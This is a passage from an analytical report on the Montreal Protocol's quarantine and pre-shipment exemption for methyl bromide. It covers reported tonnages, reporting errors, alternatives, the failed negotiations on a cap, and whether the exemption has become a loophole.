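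UNEP's main objection is that the pests are usually common diseases already present in the region. Nurseries usually fumigate many months before harvest to limit these diseases, and certification schemes typically allow low levels of them. This is closer to quality control than to quarantine. Under the IPPC, such diseases could count as regulated non-quarantine pests, the category that the Protocol lacks and that the EPA itself had declined to adopt.

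Researchers have also found that plants from fumigated soil still carried diseases, and that those diseases already occurred in the places that imported the plants. This weakens the claim that fumigation kept a new pest out, though it does not show that fumigation never does. The Parties also had doubts, and in Decision XVII/9 they asked TEAP's task force whether fumigating soil could meet quarantine standards in practice and whether the effect lasted for several months.

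American law poses a further difficulty because it covers fumigating commodities that enter or leave a place, but here the soil is fumigated and only the plants leave. The EPA treats soil fumigation as part of preparing the plants for shipment. This is plausible for a requirement like Japan's, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the law's wording.

The agency defended the 21-day limit for pre-shipment use by warning that, without it, somebody could argue that fumigating soil before planting qualified because the crop would eventually be exported. The quarantine definition has no time limit, and in the same rule the agency allowed soil fumigation as a quarantine use.

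Critics also pointed to alternatives. Spain's strawberry nurseries had replaced methyl bromide entirely with chloropicrin, alone or mixed with 1,3-dichloropropene, and Japanese growers raised runners in trays without soil. California accepted 1,3-dichloropropene as a treatment for certifying nursery plants free of nematodes. These alternatives are good reasons to stop using methyl bromide, but they do not determine whether the use counts as quarantine, because the definition does not depend on whether alternatives exist.

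The classification is therefore sound for some nursery fields and doubtful for others, depending on the pest and the destination's rules. The US government reported its tonnage by crop but not by pest or destination, so other Parties could not tell how much of the 1,476 tonnes met the EPA's own conditions.

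## How much methyl bromide the quarantine exemption covers

Governments reported consuming about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) in 2024. World QPS consumption has fallen in recent years and may now be lower than when the Parties created the exemption, although accounts of the exemption often say that it grew while ordinary uses ended. QPS use did grow in some countries. The exempt share of all methyl bromide also grew, from perhaps a seventh to nearly all, because the other uses stopped.

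### World tonnage

The Parties agreed to report exempt use only in 1999, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records, so figures for 1992 are estimates. Turning UNEP's share of about 10 percent, or the two secretariats' figure of over 15 percent, into tonnes requires a figure for controlled use:

exempt tonnes = controlled tonnes × share ÷ (1 − share)

TEAP estimates that the phase-out eliminated about 62,000 tonnes of controlled use. This makes sense only as a yearly figure, because the baselines of developed countries and Article 5 parties add up to about 72,000 tonnes a year.

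| Controlled use, tonnes a year | Exempt use if it was 10% of the total | Exempt use if it was 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 6,900 tonnes | 10,900 tonnes |
| 72,000 | 8,000 tonnes | 12,700 tonnes |

The 2024 figure is near the bottom of this range. Exempt use has risen by 16 percent or fallen by more than a third since the early 1990s, depending on the starting point, so none of these estimates supports a large increase.

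The recent direction is clearer. TEAP reports a drop of about 20 percent over the past few years, which implies an earlier level of about 10,000 tonnes. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston (2026), in *Exceptional use*, a study of methyl bromide in California, also give 10,000 tonnes as the average yearly use worldwide. The latest two years look like this:

| | 2023, tonnes | 2024, tonnes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
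| Reported QPS consumption | 7,968 | 8,003 | +0.4% |
| Reported QPS production | 8,026 | 8,935 | +11% |

World production and consumption totals should nearly match, because one country's export is another country's import. They differed by 58 tonnes in 2023, but in 2024 production exceeded consumption by about 900 tonnes. TEAP does not explain the gap. Some of the gas may have been at sea at the end of the year, or an importing country may have failed to report it. If buyers took all of the extra 900 tonnes for exempt treatments, consumption rose by 12 percent in 2024 instead of staying level.

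Only China, India, Israel, Japan and the United States still produce methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) use, and India and the United States make over three-quarters of it. The only American producer has said it will not renew its licence and will stop production by the end of 2026. Unless factories elsewhere make up the difference, the supply of exempt gas will shrink without any decision by the Parties.

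### A 25 percent rise that disappeared

In November 2025, TEAP's slides for the Parties reported that QPS use had risen by about 2,000 tonnes in 2024, or 25 percent, to roughly 10,000 tonnes. But its progress report six months later put 2024 consumption at about 8,000 tonnes, almost unchanged from the year before.

The earlier document's increase of 2,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, implies a 2023 figure of about 8,000 tonnes, which matches the later report's 7,968. TEAP must therefore have lowered its 2024 figure by about 2,000 tonnes. Confusing consumption with production would not explain the change, since production rose by only 11 percent.

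Reporting errors are the most likely cause. TEAP says MBTOC found several errors in the governments' data and corrected them with the Ozone Secretariat's help. The production figure also suggests an error, because countries could hardly have consumed 10,000 tonnes of new gas in a year when factories made 8,935 tonnes.

But TEAP does not connect the corrections to its November figure, name the governments involved or say how many tonnes the corrections removed. The amount is also surprisingly large. If one country's mistake accounted for all of it, that country would have overstated its consumption by more than the 1,706 tonnes that India, the biggest user, reported for 2024. Several smaller mistakes in the same direction could have had the same effect. Errors remain a plausible but unconfirmed explanation until TEAP or the Secretariat publishes the corrections.

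The November figure is still weak evidence that exempt use is surging. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026), a presentation to the Parties' preparatory meeting in July, kept the lower total.

### Where use rose and where it fell

Article 5 parties consumed 5,251 tonnes in 2024, 66 percent of the total, and developed countries consumed 2,752 tonnes. Developed countries' consumption has fallen considerably since 2021, but the total has changed less because consumption in Article 5 parties fluctuated over the same period.

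The national figures below come from TEAP. The earlier amount for India is calculated from TEAP's statement that India's 2024 consumption was 10 percent higher than in the previous three years.

| Country | Earlier consumption, tonnes | 2024, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| India | about 1,550 (2021–2023) | 1,706 |
| United States | about 1,600 (2023) | about 1,600 |
| New Zealand | 857 (2021) | 26 |
| Uruguay | 142 (2022) | 76 |
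| El Salvador | about 200 (2015–2023) | 75 |

India and the United States together accounted for 41 percent of the world total. Pakistan's use has risen considerably over the past decade. Australia, China and Mexico reported more in 2024 after earlier reductions, while Vietnam reported much less.

New Zealand's cut of 831 tonnes equals about two-fifths of the recent worldwide fall. Part of the cut only moved consumption to India, because New Zealand negotiated for some logs to be fumigated in the ship's hold on arrival there. TEAP thinks similar moves may help explain why use has fallen in developed countries without falling as much worldwide. This doesn't appear to be the main explanation for New Zealand's cut, since India's consumption rose by only about 155 tonnes, less than a fifth of that amount, although a fall in other Indian uses could have hidden a larger transfer. New Zealand also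 replaced or recaptured much of its gas.

A country's methyl bromide consumption can depend heavily on another country's import rules. India requires Uruguayan logs to arrive already fumigated, and Uruguay's consumption rose when its log exports to India expanded in 2022 and fell when they shrank the next year. These changes are little evidence of how willing Uruguay was to use alternatives.

El Salvador's figures are harder to interpret. The country hosts a regional plant and animal health organisation that handles methyl bromide imports for its nine members. Some members report their own consumption, Panama and Belize report none, and MBTOC is unsure how the rest divide the amounts. El Salvador's apparent decline could therefore reflect less fumigation across Central America or a change in which countries report the consumption.

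Since 1986, 151 Parties have reported some QPS use, but only about 50 have done so in the past five years. The ten largest users accounted for 88 percent of the past decade's total. A minority of countries increased their use, but they included some of the largest users.

### How a rule on pallets raised demand

Some of the demand for exempt gas came from a change in plant-health rules. Beetles and other pests can travel in the rough wood of pallets and crates, whatever the cargo. In 2002 the members of the IPPC adopted a common standard for this packaging, ISPM 15. Exporters could either heat the wood to 56°C throughout for at least 30 minutes or fumigate it with methyl bromide. A stamp on the wood shows that it has been treated.

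As importing countries adopted the standard, exporters of machinery or ceramic tiles needed a quarantine treatment for their crates, even though the goods inside couldn't carry plant pests. Because each new requirement was official, the fumigation was automatically exempt. Demand then grew with trade in manufactured goods as well as farm products. For exporters without access to a heat chamber, methyl bromide was the obvious choice, since fumigators already had the gas and could treat the packaging at the port.

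Chinese fumigators used 897.8 tonnes of methyl bromide on wood packaging from 2012 to 2014, or about 300 tonnes a year. That was about 3 percent of world QPS consumption, taking the world total as 10,000 tonnes a year. Not all of this use should be attributed to ISPM 15, because some importing countries had required treatment of wood packaging before 2002.

By 2023 China's use of methyl bromide on packaging had dropped to 2 tonnes, as exporters switched almost entirely to heat treatment. The standard had raised demand for treated wood, but exporters used methyl bromide to meet part of that demand only while it was more convenient than heat.

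### Why the share grew even though the tonnage did not

The claim that exempt use has grown is strongest when it refers to a share, but the share can rise without anyone fumigating an extra crate. Suppose that exempt use stays at exactly 10,000 tonnes a year while controlled use falls from the 62,000 tonnes that TEAP says the phase-out eliminated:

| Controlled use, tonnes | Exempt use, tonnes | Exempt share of all use |
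|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 10,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 2.85 | 10,000 | 99.97% |

The last row uses Canada's exemption for 2025, the final one for a controlled use. Even if quarantine use had fallen to 8,000 tonnes by then, its share would have risen from 14 percent to 99.96 percent. The share therefore measures how well the controls on other uses worked, and is almost no help in judging whether governments were applying the quarantine exemption too broadly.

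The same caution applies to the split between richer and poorer countries. Article 5 parties, the developing countries, accounted for two-thirds of exempt use in 2024. Their share rose partly because use grew in India and Pakistan, but it would have risen even without that growth because developed countries cut back.

When exempt use was a seventh of the total, the Parties could do far more for the ozone layer by restricting ordinary fumigation. Now almost any further cut in reported use has to come from quarantine and pre-shipment. TEAP estimates that pre-shipment accounts for about 3,000 tonnes of the exempt use and that virtually all of it has effective alternatives. That would leave about 5,000 tonnes for quarantine, some of which TEAP expects countries to need for a long time. These amounts are approximate because governments only have to report a combined total, and many still confuse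 the two categories.

### Use outside the reported totals

Undeclared use of methyl bromide would make reported consumption too low. TEAP warns that recent surveys have found such use in sectors where neither exemption applies, and it cites the California study as evidence that controlled uses may be continuing unreported.

The study supports this only weakly. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston used California's pesticide register, which lists only uses that applicators reported to the state. They found methyl bromide use in 36 of California's 58 counties between 2016 and 2022. In four of the five leading counties, the main uses were soil fumigation and nurseries or greenhouses.

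Some of this may have fallen outside both exemptions, but there are also lawful explanations. The United States counts fumigation of some nursery soil as quarantine use, California strawberry growers had a critical-use exemption in 2016, and growers could also use old stocks. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston did not compare the state's records with US government reports under the Protocol, so their results cannot show that the government left anything out.

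The California figures are more useful for showing where exempt gas goes. Fumigation outside agriculture, which includes treatment of traded goods, used 582 tonnes in the state over the seven years, or about 83 tonnes a year. That is about 5 percent of recent US consumption for quarantine and pre-shipment, even though the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach handle about 40 percent of the country's container imports by sea. Most American exempt gas must therefore go to other states or to soil and nursery plants. California is the only state that publishes such records, so outsiders cannot trace the rest.

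Even these records have gaps. Applicators report their own use and may choose the wrong category. For fumigation outside agriculture, the records give only monthly totals by county, so it is impossible to link an amount to a particular warehouse or cargo.

### What the air shows

Atmospheric measurements can help check governments' reports because they include undeclared gas. The concentration of methyl bromide fell as controlled use declined, then levelled off from about 2019. TEAP estimates that QPS treatments release 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year, or 75 to 88 percent of reported consumption. It thinks the concentration is unlikely to fall further unless emissions from these treatments or from unknown sources decrease.

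The levelling-off is consistent with exempt use now being the main remaining human source that governments report, but it is not evidence that exempt use grew. Methyl bromide breaks down quickly, so its concentration soon settles where removal balances emissions. A level concentration suggests that total emissions, natural and human, have been fairly steady.

The instruments also didn't measure the 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes directly. The estimate starts from the amounts that governments reported, so it can't independently confirm them. The share that escapes varies greatly with equipment. At the New Zealand port of Tauranga, fumigators used 40 tonnes on export logs but released only 0.8 tonnes, because they captured the rest on activated carbon.

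Reported QPS consumption fell by about 2,000 tonnes in recent years, yet the concentration of methyl bromide in the air stopped declining. If roughly four-fifths of the gas normally escapes, emissions should have fallen by about 1,600 tonnes. That change may have been too small to stand out from natural variation. Otherwise, another source increased or the reported fall was partly an error. Worldwide measurements cannot show which explanation is right, because methyl bromide from fumigation is identical to methyl bromide from the sea.

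Methyl bromide in the air is easier to trace near its source. A state monitor in west Long Beach, near two fumigation plants, recorded an average of 2.1 parts per billion from January 2023 to April 2024, above California's reference level of about 1.2 for long-term exposure. The hourly reading exceeded 900 twice. Ornelas Van Horne and Johnston found that monthly concentrations in 2023 tended to rise and fall with the amount of gas used in Los Angeles County, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Concentrations peaked from February to April, when grapes were arriving from Chile and Peru. The correlation is imprecise because it uses a single year of monthly data from one monitor, but the timing and location make fumigation the obvious source.

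Exempt methyl bromide emissions are a significant source of ozone depletion, but not the largest avoidable one. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) estimates that ending them would return ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine to their 1980 level two years sooner, while ending emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials in factories would bring that date forward by almost four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists a new chapter on these gases, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

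### Unexplained emissions in China

The largest unexplained emissions are in China. TEAP reports that *Unexplained high and persistent methyl bromide emissions in China* (Hu et al., 2024) found emissions of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year that known sources did not account for. The upper figure is more than the whole world reported consuming for quarantine and pre-shipment in 2024.

China's declared exempt use is much too small to explain such an amount. India reported the most of any country in 2024, at 1,706 tonnes, and China has sharply reduced its use in recent years. Leaks from chemical factories, which use methyl bromide as a raw material, do not seem to be enough either. The amount reported worldwide for this purpose was only 3,052 tonnes in 2024, and factories convert most of it into other chemicals. Even if all of it had escaped in China, that would be less than the lower estimate.

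That leaves undeclared production or use, underestimated natural sources, or a combination. *Pollution Characteristics and Assessment of Carcinogenic and Non-Carcinogenic Risks*, a study of air in the south-western city of Mianyang, found methyl bromide at about 15 parts per trillion above the global background of roughly 7. Its possible explanations were soil fumigation before 2019, rapeseed, which is widely grown there, and burning wood and crop waste. Wind soon carries the gas away, so fumigation would explain later readings only if it had continued. Rapeseed and burning could raise concentrations without any pesticide use.

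If the unexplained emissions came from undeclared quarantine treatments, exempt use would be larger than reported. If they came from illegal soil fumigation, they would be a breach of the phase-out that the Parties could not fix by narrowing the quarantine exemption, although legal trade in exempt gas might make illegal supplies easier to hide. Emissions from rapeseed would involve neither exempt use nor a breach. Hu and colleagues' finding is a strong reason to doubt that the world's methyl bromide accounts are complete, but it is not evidence that any of the unexplained emissions came from exempt uses.

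## Why the quarantine exemption has no limit

The quarantine and pre-shipment exemption has no limit because the Parties would have to agree to create one, and they never have. They make nearly all their decisions by consensus, so a few governments could block a cap. When talks on restricting quarantine use failed, fumigators kept using methyl bromide. The limit for critical uses, by contrast, was zero, so a lasting deadlock would have left growers with no new supply.

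### The attempts to restrict it

The European Union led most of the attempts. The 1999 package that obliged governments to report their exempt use grew out of an EU proposal, according to the environmental news site edie. In 2004 the Parties commissioned a survey of exempt uses, which Scoop's *Parties Move To Protect World’s Vital Ozone Layer* described as a possible first step towards controlling them. Experts at the time estimated exempt use at about 11,000 tons in 2002 and 18,000 in 2004, and suspected the true amounts were higher because some countries did not report fully. If the 2004 figure was right, exempt use has since fallen by more than half.

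The main effort to reduce exempt use began in Doha in November 2008, when the European Community, Mexico and Switzerland proposed a decision that included a survey of where and how fumigators used the gas. A sponsor argued that the survey was vital for identifying alternatives. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–20 November 2008* (2008) records the objections. One Party thought that much of the information already existed, and another doubted that governments could collect more in time. A developing country said it could not carry out a survey unless the Multilateral Fund paid for it. Others insisted that the Fund could not pay because the Protocol did not control quarantine use, so the exemption itself hindered the collection of information that might have helped to narrow it.

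The Parties settled for a review of existing information. In Decision XX/6 they asked TEAP to assess the main exempt uses, the alternatives and the barriers to adopting them, and to explain, for any use that still had no alternative, why none was feasible. They urged governments with missing reports to submit them by April 2009, and asked the committee that examines possible breaches of the treaty to look into the reporting. They also encouraged governments to write national strategies for reducing use or emissions. MBTOC could hold up a critical-use request when a country's strategy was out of date, but a government faced no penalty for not writing a quarantine strategy.

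A year later, in Port Ghalib, Egypt, the EU proposed that the 2010 meeting consider a freeze and cap on production and consumption for exempt uses. Its draft also asked the Parties to consider ending particular uses where feasible alternatives existed. One developed country and several developing ones, unnamed in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2009* (2009), opposed a freeze because they had no suitable alternatives. Several others wanted time to consult agencies and businesses at home. The negotiators deleted the paragraph on the freeze, so the Parties did not agree to discuss one in 2010.

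A lack of alternatives is a good reason not to ban a treatment, but a weaker reason to reject a freeze, which would have let fumigators go on using as much as before. The opponents could have made a stronger case by arguing that demand can rise suddenly, as it did when snails infested the port of Houston. A rigid national cap might have stopped some of those treatments, but the Parties could have added an emergency reserve, as they had for critical uses.

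In 2009 the parties adopted a decision that did not require anyone to use less methyl bromide. In it, they reminded governments to report, asked TEAP for another study, and encouraged better fumigation practice and incentives such as deposit and rebate schemes. China had called for money from the Multilateral Fund and technical help from developed countries, and Jordan asked for similar funding in 2011.

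In Bangkok in 2010, the EU asked for information instead of a limit. Under its draft, all governments would monitor which sectors used the gas and send the available data by 31 January 2011, and TEAP would assess the data for each Party. Some governments questioned the purpose, and several said the assessment was outside TEAP's mandate. The EU revised the draft, but some Parties would not accept wording that only encouraged them to report their main categories of use, or that mentioned developing a strategic view of quarantine use. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–12 November 2010* (2010), the meeting adopted no decision on the subject.

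The Parties did agree on a decision in Bali in 2011, where MBTOC told them that existing alternatives could replace 30 to 35 percent of exempt use. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 November 2011* (2011), the Parties encouraged one another to record exempt use accurately and invited governments to send the details to the Ozone Secretariat. They also asked governments to ensure that their rules did not require fumigating a shipment both before departure and on arrival unless someone had identified a risk of infestation. This last request could have reduced use directly, but it had no target or penalty.

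In 2012 the Parties set a deadline of 31 March 2013 for submitting the details, though the Ozone Secretariat was to remind governments that this was voluntary. That November, the Secretariat and the IPPC also signed an agreement to promote alternatives and limit unwarranted emissions (IISD, 2012). By then the Parties were no longer discussing a cap, and governments still did not have to report which goods they fumigated.

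### Why exporters cannot change alone

A strawberry grower who gave up methyl bromide needed a legal substitute and a crop that still made money. A log exporter also needs the importing country's consent. New Zealand exporters could start using phosphine from cylinders on logs for China only after the two governments agreed. New Zealand's regulator has approved ethane dinitrile, another fumigant, for export logs, but TEAP notes that trading partners must still accept it.

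Some import rules accept methyl bromide as the only treatment. Others require goods to be free of pests without naming a method, so an exporter can try something else but loses the sale if inspectors find a live insect. The importing country has little reason to risk a new treatment, because it would suffer the damage if the treatment failed but share the benefit to the ozone layer with everyone else.

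A quarantine treatment also has to kill almost every pest. One benchmark, called probit 9, is a kill rate of 99.9968 percent, or 32 survivors in a million. In a shipment with 10,000 insects, a treatment that met this standard would leave an average of 0.3 alive, compared with 100 for one that killed 99 percent.

It takes a very large trial to demonstrate such a rate. Suppose that every insect in the trial dies. To be 95 percent confident that the treatment meets the benchmark, researchers need a trial so large that this result would have had at most a 5 percent chance if the true kill rate were any lower:

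0.999968ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 94,000 insects

The trial also has to cover the life stage that is hardest to kill, which was the egg in tests of phosphine on the papaya mealybug.

Proof that a treatment works against one species doesn't show that it works against another. In the year to spring 2026, IPPC members approved irradiation against three species of mealybug, each with its own minimum dose. They also withdrew approval for irradiation against three species of fruit fly, presumably because the doses had been too low. A treatment must also leave the product fit to sell, and in 2009 UNEP's task force listed shelf life among the barriers to new treatments. If a country exports five kinds of fruit to four markets, and each fruit has three pests of concern, it might have to show that a substitute works for up to 60 combinations of fruit, market and pest.

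No single substitute does everything that methyl bromide does. The examples below come from TEAP.

| Alternative | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Used cars leaving Japan, at 60°C for 10 minutes | Needs a large insulated shed |
| Phosphine | Logs shipped from New Zealand to China | Highly toxic, and some grain insects have become resistant |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Bananas and pineapples arriving in Japan | Usually only for fruit that people peel |
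| Ethyl formate | Grapes, citrus and kiwifruit imported into the United States | Mainly for pests on the surface |
| Ethane dinitrile | Wood products accepted by Australia, Malaysia, South Korea, South Africa and Uruguay | Still awaiting registration in Europe |
| Irradiation | Fresh produce exported from Australia | Few facilities, which are expensive to build |
| Warm air with very little oxygen | Nuts in Vietnam, in 40 minutes | Mostly for dry goods |

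Substitutes can also lose their approval. In 2024 the EU banned sulfuryl fluoride for preserving wood and controlling insects, citing risks to health and a lack of data on how well it worked. Regulators are tightening workplace limits for phosphine, another substitute. A government that gave up methyl bromide for one of these gases could later lose the substitute as well.

### The case for keeping the exemption

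The strongest argument for the exemption is that an insect that gets in and breeds may be impossible to remove, whereas the methyl bromide that escapes from an unnecessary fumigation is gone from the air within a few years. The brown marmorated stink bug, native to East Asia, has already spread to North America, Europe and Chile, where it damages many crops. To keep it out, Australia and New Zealand require treatment of a wide range of cargo during seven months of the year.

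Even a single pest could be expensive. If a weaker treatment let in one extra pest every 50 years, and eradicating it cost NZ$94 million, the amount New Zealand spent on tree-eating moths, the average would be about NZ$1.9 million a year. But a substitute that kills the same share of the pest as methyl bromide should add almost no risk.

The argument also does not justify exempting pre-shipment treatments, which target common pests that may already live in both countries. It does not require an unlimited exemption either, because governments can deal with emergencies separately. In July 2025, for example, New Zealand declared a special emergency over a termite found on a large yacht and temporarily approved sulfuryl fluoride to kill it.

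### Countries that cut use without a cap

The European Union banned the sale and use of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment from 18 March 2010, though the European Commission could still authorise temporary use in an emergency, case by case. The EU proposed a worldwide freeze in Port Ghalib four months before its own ban took effect, so it had little to lose from a freeze, while other governments had more.

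The ban applied to fumigation inside the EU, so it did not stop exporters elsewhere from using methyl bromide on goods bound for Europe. European exporters still had to meet other countries' rules, and they turned to sulfuryl fluoride for logs and containers going to China and other markets. European authorities became alarmed at how much of this potent greenhouse gas the exporters were using. Exporters are now considering stripping the bark from logs or treating them with water, and some projects aim to capture the sulfuryl fluoride.

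New Zealand made the largest recent cut, from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 in 2022 and 26 in 2024. TEAP attributes the spread of recapture there mainly to a health rule that lowered the permitted concentration in the air from 5 parts per million to 1. Fumigators at ports met the new limit by trapping the gas on activated carbon. The extra cost gave exporters more reason to remove the bark from logs instead of fumigating them. Officials also changed the rules on gas concentrations under the fumigation covers so that fumigators could give logs the required exposure with less gas.

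Phosphine replaced much of the rest. Exporters now use it to treat logs in the ship's hold on the way to China, and they strip the bark from logs on deck. TEAP estimates that the treatment in the holds replaces about 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year. That is plausible, because fumigating all 19.2 million cubic metres of logs that New Zealand sent to China in 2025 would have taken about 2,300 tonnes at the 120 grams per cubic metre that China may require. But New Zealand consumed less than 1,000 tonnes in 2021, so exporters must have switched much of the trade before then. The estimate measures the methyl bromide that exporters would otherwise need, which is much more than the recent fall in consumption.

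Part of the fall in New Zealand's figures was only a move to India. Fumigators also used 40 tonnes on logs at the port of Tauranga, more than the whole country reported consuming in 2024. They may have drawn on stocks, or the two figures may cover different years. Recapture does not explain the low consumption figures, because a country could capture nearly all its gas and still report the same consumption.

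China's switch to heat for wood packaging was simpler because the international packaging standard already accepted heat, and exporters did not have to negotiate with each importing country. The standard had once increased demand for methyl bromide, but it is a good model for ending the chemical's use because an agreement that lets many importers accept a substitute at once removes the exporter's main obstacle.

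Japan reduced its methyl bromide use by fumigating fewer imports. For the past twenty years, its officials have regularly reviewed the list of pests that require quarantine treatment and removed some of them. This reduced the number of fumigations, and no foreign government had to approve the change. Japan also imported fewer logs, because of high tariffs and bans, and more sawn timber and plywood, which do not need treatment. TEAP does not say how much of the decline came from each cause.

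These cases show that large reductions were possible without a treaty cap, but they don't show that governments in general would make them. Each reduction depended on local circumstances, such as a health rule or an importer willing to review its list. India and Pakistan increased their use of methyl bromide over the same period. Treatments can differ even for the same pest. Japanese exporters heat cars to kill the stink bug, while fumigators in Kenya use methyl bromide against it.

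### Pressures on the remaining use

In its 2026 report, TEAP suggested that the Parties consider limiting the exemption for pre-shipment and concentrating on quarantine. Pre-shipment use, which TEAP considers almost entirely replaceable, is about 37 percent of exempt use. That is close to the 30 to 35 percent that MBTOC called replaceable in 2011, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one also covered quarantine treatments. Still, the uses that are easiest to replace have evidently continued despite fifteen years of better substitutes.

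Workplace health rules may do more to limit quarantine use of methyl bromide than the Parties have. Several countries that use the gas for quarantine have lowered the permitted workplace concentration from 5 parts per million to 1, or plan to. Fumigators then need a wider empty zone around each treatment, and busy ports have little room for one. Recapturing the gas allows a smaller zone but costs more. Studies of South Korean fumigation workers support stricter limits. They found hazardous exposures and, even in workers without symptoms, possible effects on the nervous system. In February 2025, exposure to the gas at a factory in Perai, Malaysia, killed one worker and left another in critical condition.

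Supply may also tighten when the only American producer stops making methyl bromide at the end of 2026. The Protocol allows American buyers to import the gas for quarantine and factories in other countries to make more of it, so the closure could raise prices or just move production abroad. Higher prices would encourage some users to switch to alternatives, as they did in New Zealand, but exporters to countries that require methyl bromide would have to pay more or lose the market.

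At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the Parties limited MBTOC to reporting every two years, subject to their specific needs. They made the same change for the committee on foams, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Governments must still report their total exempt use every year, but MBTOC found the recent errors in those reports by checking them against other data. Now that MBTOC will report less often, the Parties may learn of such errors later unless they ask for an update.

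## Whether a well-justified exemption tends to become a loophole

The quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) exemption dates from 1992, but its age alone does not make it a loophole. A loophole is use that an exemption permits although the reason given for the exemption does not cover it. If the reason lasts, the exemption can last too without becoming one. An exemption can also contain a loophole from the start and still end. Methyl bromide provides an example of each combination:

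| | Use that ended | Use that continues |
|---|---|---|
| The reason covered it | Fumigation for strawberry runners at Toolangi, where the legal substitutes damaged the plants | Fumigation against a quarantine pest when the importing country accepts no other treatment |
| The reason did not cover it | Part of the new American supply for 2005, when companies already held large stocks | Pre-shipment fumigation of grain where a substitute works as well |

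In 2005 the North American branch of the Pesticide Action Network attacked the critical-use exemptions for American growers in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole*. Some of the growers' use does fit the definition of a loophole, but the critical-use exemption is the one that ended.

How much QPS use counts as a loophole depends on how one states the reason for the exemption. The table below applies two expert estimates to the roughly 8,000 tonnes that governments reported for 2024. The Ozone Secretariat reported in 2024 that substitutes for most pre-shipment treatments could replace 30 to 40 percent of QPS use. In 2009, UNEP's task force estimated that perhaps 80 percent of quarantine and pre-shipment use combined was technically replaceable.

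| Reason for the exemption | Use that the reason does not cover | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Trade needs whatever treatments officials require | Almost none, if governments apply the definitions correctly | Near zero |
| Some treatments have no alternative that users could adopt now | Most pre-shipment use | 2,400–3,200 |
| Some treatments have no alternative that works | Most QPS use | 6,400 |

The middle version is closest to the Parties' original reason. The last version is too strict, because a treatment that kills the pest doesn't help an exporter until the importing country approves it. The task force warned that such obstacles would make 80 percent hard to reach.

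### The argument in five premises

The argument that a well-justified exemption tends to become a loophole runs as follows:

1. The reason for the exemption is sound for some uses.
2. The exempt category is wider than the reason.
3. Those who benefit from the exemption decide what qualifies.
4. No cap or expiry date forces a new decision.
5. The exempt supply weakens the search for substitutes.

Uses that the reason does not cover therefore persist.

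An exemption category that is too wide is enough to create a loophole. The loophole might stay open because parties judge for themselves what qualifies, the exemption has no expiry date, and demand for substitutes is weak. The exemption's sound justification also helps to keep it open, because people who want to protect the whole category can point to its best cases, as opponents of the proposed freeze did in 2009.

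### How far the reasons reached

Both exemptions were well justified for some uses. UNEP's task force found no effective alternative for some fruit that can carry codling moth, whose larvae bore into apples, or for grain at risk from khapra beetle, a destructive storage pest. It also found none for some logs exported with bark on or for wooden packaging that exporters could not heat. TEAP (2026) still expects many countries to need methyl bromide for particular quarantine pests in the long term.

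The case for exempting pre-shipment treatments was weaker from the beginning. These treatments target common pests, so only the trade argument supports exempting them, and that argument depends on whether exporters have another way to deliver clean goods.

The QPS category is wider than its justification warrants because its definitions do not depend on whether an alternative exists. A treatment that was irreplaceable in 1992 stays exempt after a good substitute appears. Under the critical-use test, reviewers checked for alternatives with each new request, so that category could shrink as substitutes improved. In UNEP's Decision Ex.II/1, the Parties recognised that alternatives existed for most uses but were not always feasible in the circumstances of a particular nomination. The critical-use category was still too wide in places, because governments alone judged market disruption and growers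 largely judged the condition of their own fields.

A wide category is practical because a ship with infested cargo cannot wait for a yearly meeting, and reviewers could not assess every combination of product, pest and destination. Any simple rule will exempt some treatments that do not need an exemption. This is a good argument for broad rules in emergencies and for newly discovered pests. It is less convincing for export grain, where the same companies treat the same product against the same insects every season, so a government could review the practice in advance.

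### Who decides what qualifies

National authorities decide what counts as quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) use, and in the United States fumigators certify their own purchases. But a plant-health agency gains nothing from the sale of methyl bromide, although it may want to protect its country's exporters or avoid blame for an outbreak. The importing country often sets the treatment requirement and gets the protection, while the exporter pays.

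Some governments have used this discretion strictly. Chile withdrew its claim that soil fumigation for strawberry runners was quarantine use, and the European Union banned QPS use altogether. Leaving the decision to national authorities therefore allows a loophole to develop but doesn't make one inevitable.

Ignorance can have the same effect as self-interest. The Ozone Secretariat reported that confusion persisted about which treatments qualified, and the Parties noted in a decision on stocks and QPS uses that some governments might not know of specific alternatives. The institutions that could inform them were weakly connected to each other. The agreement between the ozone and plant-protection secretariats expired in 2017, and in April 2024 no expert belonged to both MBTOC and the panel that assesses treatments for the plant-protection treaty.

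Self-certification also makes errors hard to find. For 2007, UNEP's task force found that developed countries had reported about 1,300 tonnes more exempt consumption than it could trace to actual fumigation. It found similar gaps in each year from 2003, for a five-year total of about 6,500 tonnes, mostly in the United States. Companies may have been building up stocks for later quarantine treatments. The task force could not say where the gas had gone, though it did not find that any had gone to uses that did not qualify.

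Critical uses, by contrast, needed the other Parties' approval. This check made a difference, especially for later applicants, whose requests the Parties cut heavily. It was less effective in the early years, when MBTOC accepted claims it could not verify and the United States withheld the size of its stocks.

### Whether anyone has to decide again

The two exemptions differ most clearly in what happens if the Parties fail to agree. Critical uses would have ended because each permission lasted only a year, while quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) use would continue.

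The Parties did not always judge an exemption afresh when it expired. They renewed almost the same amount for Toolangi for more than a decade. But reviewers could ask for new evidence at each renewal, and a government that stopped applying lost its exemption without anyone having to vote against it.

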